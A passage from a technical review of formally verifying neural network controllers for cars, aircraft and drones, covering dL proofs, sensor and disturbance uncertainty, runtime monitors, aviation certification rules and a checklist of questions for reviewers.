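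*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the approach to a car on a single highway lane, using a theorem prover for dL. In its proof, the controller must react at least once every T seconds, but the intervals can otherwise vary. The available braking force can also vary within limits, and the other car may accelerate or brake at any time. The model sets the acceleration to zero when a braking car has stopped, so no car drives backwards. The proof keeps all these limits as symbols, so it holds for any values that satisfy the stated conditions.

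The study modeled the driving task from its written specification, but found that the networks had learned in a simulator that did not match that specification. Prebet and colleagues tried to repair the mismatch and then found many cases in which two trained networks broke the safety conditions. A network can therefore do well in the simulator and still violate the conditions of the proof. An inaccurate specification is an equally serious problem, because a proof based on it may not apply to the real car.

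These dL proofs treat the network as exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) adds bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation. It models the control loop as a game in which one player chooses the commands and the other introduces the errors. A proof then shows that the controller stays safe whatever errors the second player introduces within the bounds.

### Sensors, disturbances and plant parameters

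Most of the proofs discussed so far assume the controller receives the true state. To include sensor error, the analysis widens the box it passes to the network but not the box it passes to the plant simulation. Suppose the sensor in the example loop can be off by 0.2. The state after one period is then 0.5x plus or minus 0.1, so the box [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.6, 0.6] and the loop remains safe. Over further periods the box shrinks toward [−0.2, 0.2], the size of the sensor error, instead of toward zero as it did without the error.

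Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat estimation error as an opponent that always picks the worst value. In one of their cases, an aircraft taxis along a runway's centre line while a neural network estimates its position and heading from a wing camera. They note that the error bounds can always be wide enough to cover every error in operation, but nobody knows those errors beforehand. For a camera, the bound has to come from tests, so the proof depends on the test evidence as much as on the mathematics, and unfamiliar weather may produce a larger error than any test did.

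A disturbance such as wind can change during a period, so an analysis that treats it as constant covers fewer cases. The competition's unicycle has a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach treats this as an unknown constant. The simplification probably doesn't matter here, since the disturbance can change the speed by only about 0.001 over the ten seconds. It could matter with strong gusts, just as a varying command can move an oscillator much further than a constant one.

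Plant parameters need intervals for the same reason. The quadrotor in the competition has a mass of exactly 1.4, and the drone in the 2020 ACAS Xu proof flies at exactly 700 feet per second. A drone that is 1% faster travels 140 feet farther in 20 seconds, more than a quarter of the collision radius. The analyst can add an uncertain speed to the state in the same way as an uncertain command. This widens the enclosure, so some cells that were safe at exactly 700 feet per second may become undecided.

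Idealised assumptions weaken a proof of safety much more than a counterexample. Bak and Tran argue that the collision avoidance system should be safe at least under their ideal conditions. A collision under those conditions is therefore a strong reason to reject the controller, but a proof of safety under them does not cover noise, delays or turning intruders.

A monitor can detect departures from the model during operation. Prebet and colleagues describe the ModelPlex method, which turns a dL proof into a formula that a computer can check at runtime. If the network outputs a command outside the proved envelope, a fallback controller takes over. A related check detects when the surroundings stop behaving as modelled. The VeriPhy tool generates the monitor's code with a proof that covers its machine arithmetic. With this setup, the network needs no proof of its own, but the fallback must be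 safe in every state where it may have to take over.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation has rules for formal evidence in DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the software standard ED-12C/DO-178C. It lets formal analysis replace some testing if the method is sound and the applicant justifies all assumptions, including those about the target computer. Most of the gaps above are assumptions that an applicant would have to justify.

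However, the supplement covers how to show that software meets its requirements, and a neural controller often has no complete requirements at item level. The planned machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, should address this, but it is still a draft, and its first release leaves out the most critical assurance levels, A and B. An applicant who wants credit for a closed-loop proof at level A or B should therefore agree with the authority beforehand on what the proof will replace.

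### Questions for the reviewer

1. Do the enclosures cover every instant up to the horizon, or only the readings?
2. Does the proof concern the differential equation or a step formula? If it is a formula, where is the enclosure of its error?
3. When does each command take effect in the model, and how much can the control period vary in the real computer?
4. Does the starting set include every state and initial command with which the loop can begin?
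5. Which parts of the tool round outwards, and which use ordinary floating point?
6. Are the weights, normalisation constants and number format the same as in the deployed controller? How large can the difference between its outputs and those of the ideal network be?
7. If two commands have nearly equal scores, does the analysis follow both?
8. Has a second tool or an independent checker confirmed the computed sets, and do simulated runs stay inside them?
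9. What happens after the horizon? If the guarantee has no time limit, which set maps into itself, or who proved the control envelope?
10. Which sensor errors, disturbances and parameter ranges does the proof include, and what measurements support them?
11. What will the system do if it leaves the conditions of the proof during operation, and how will it detect this?
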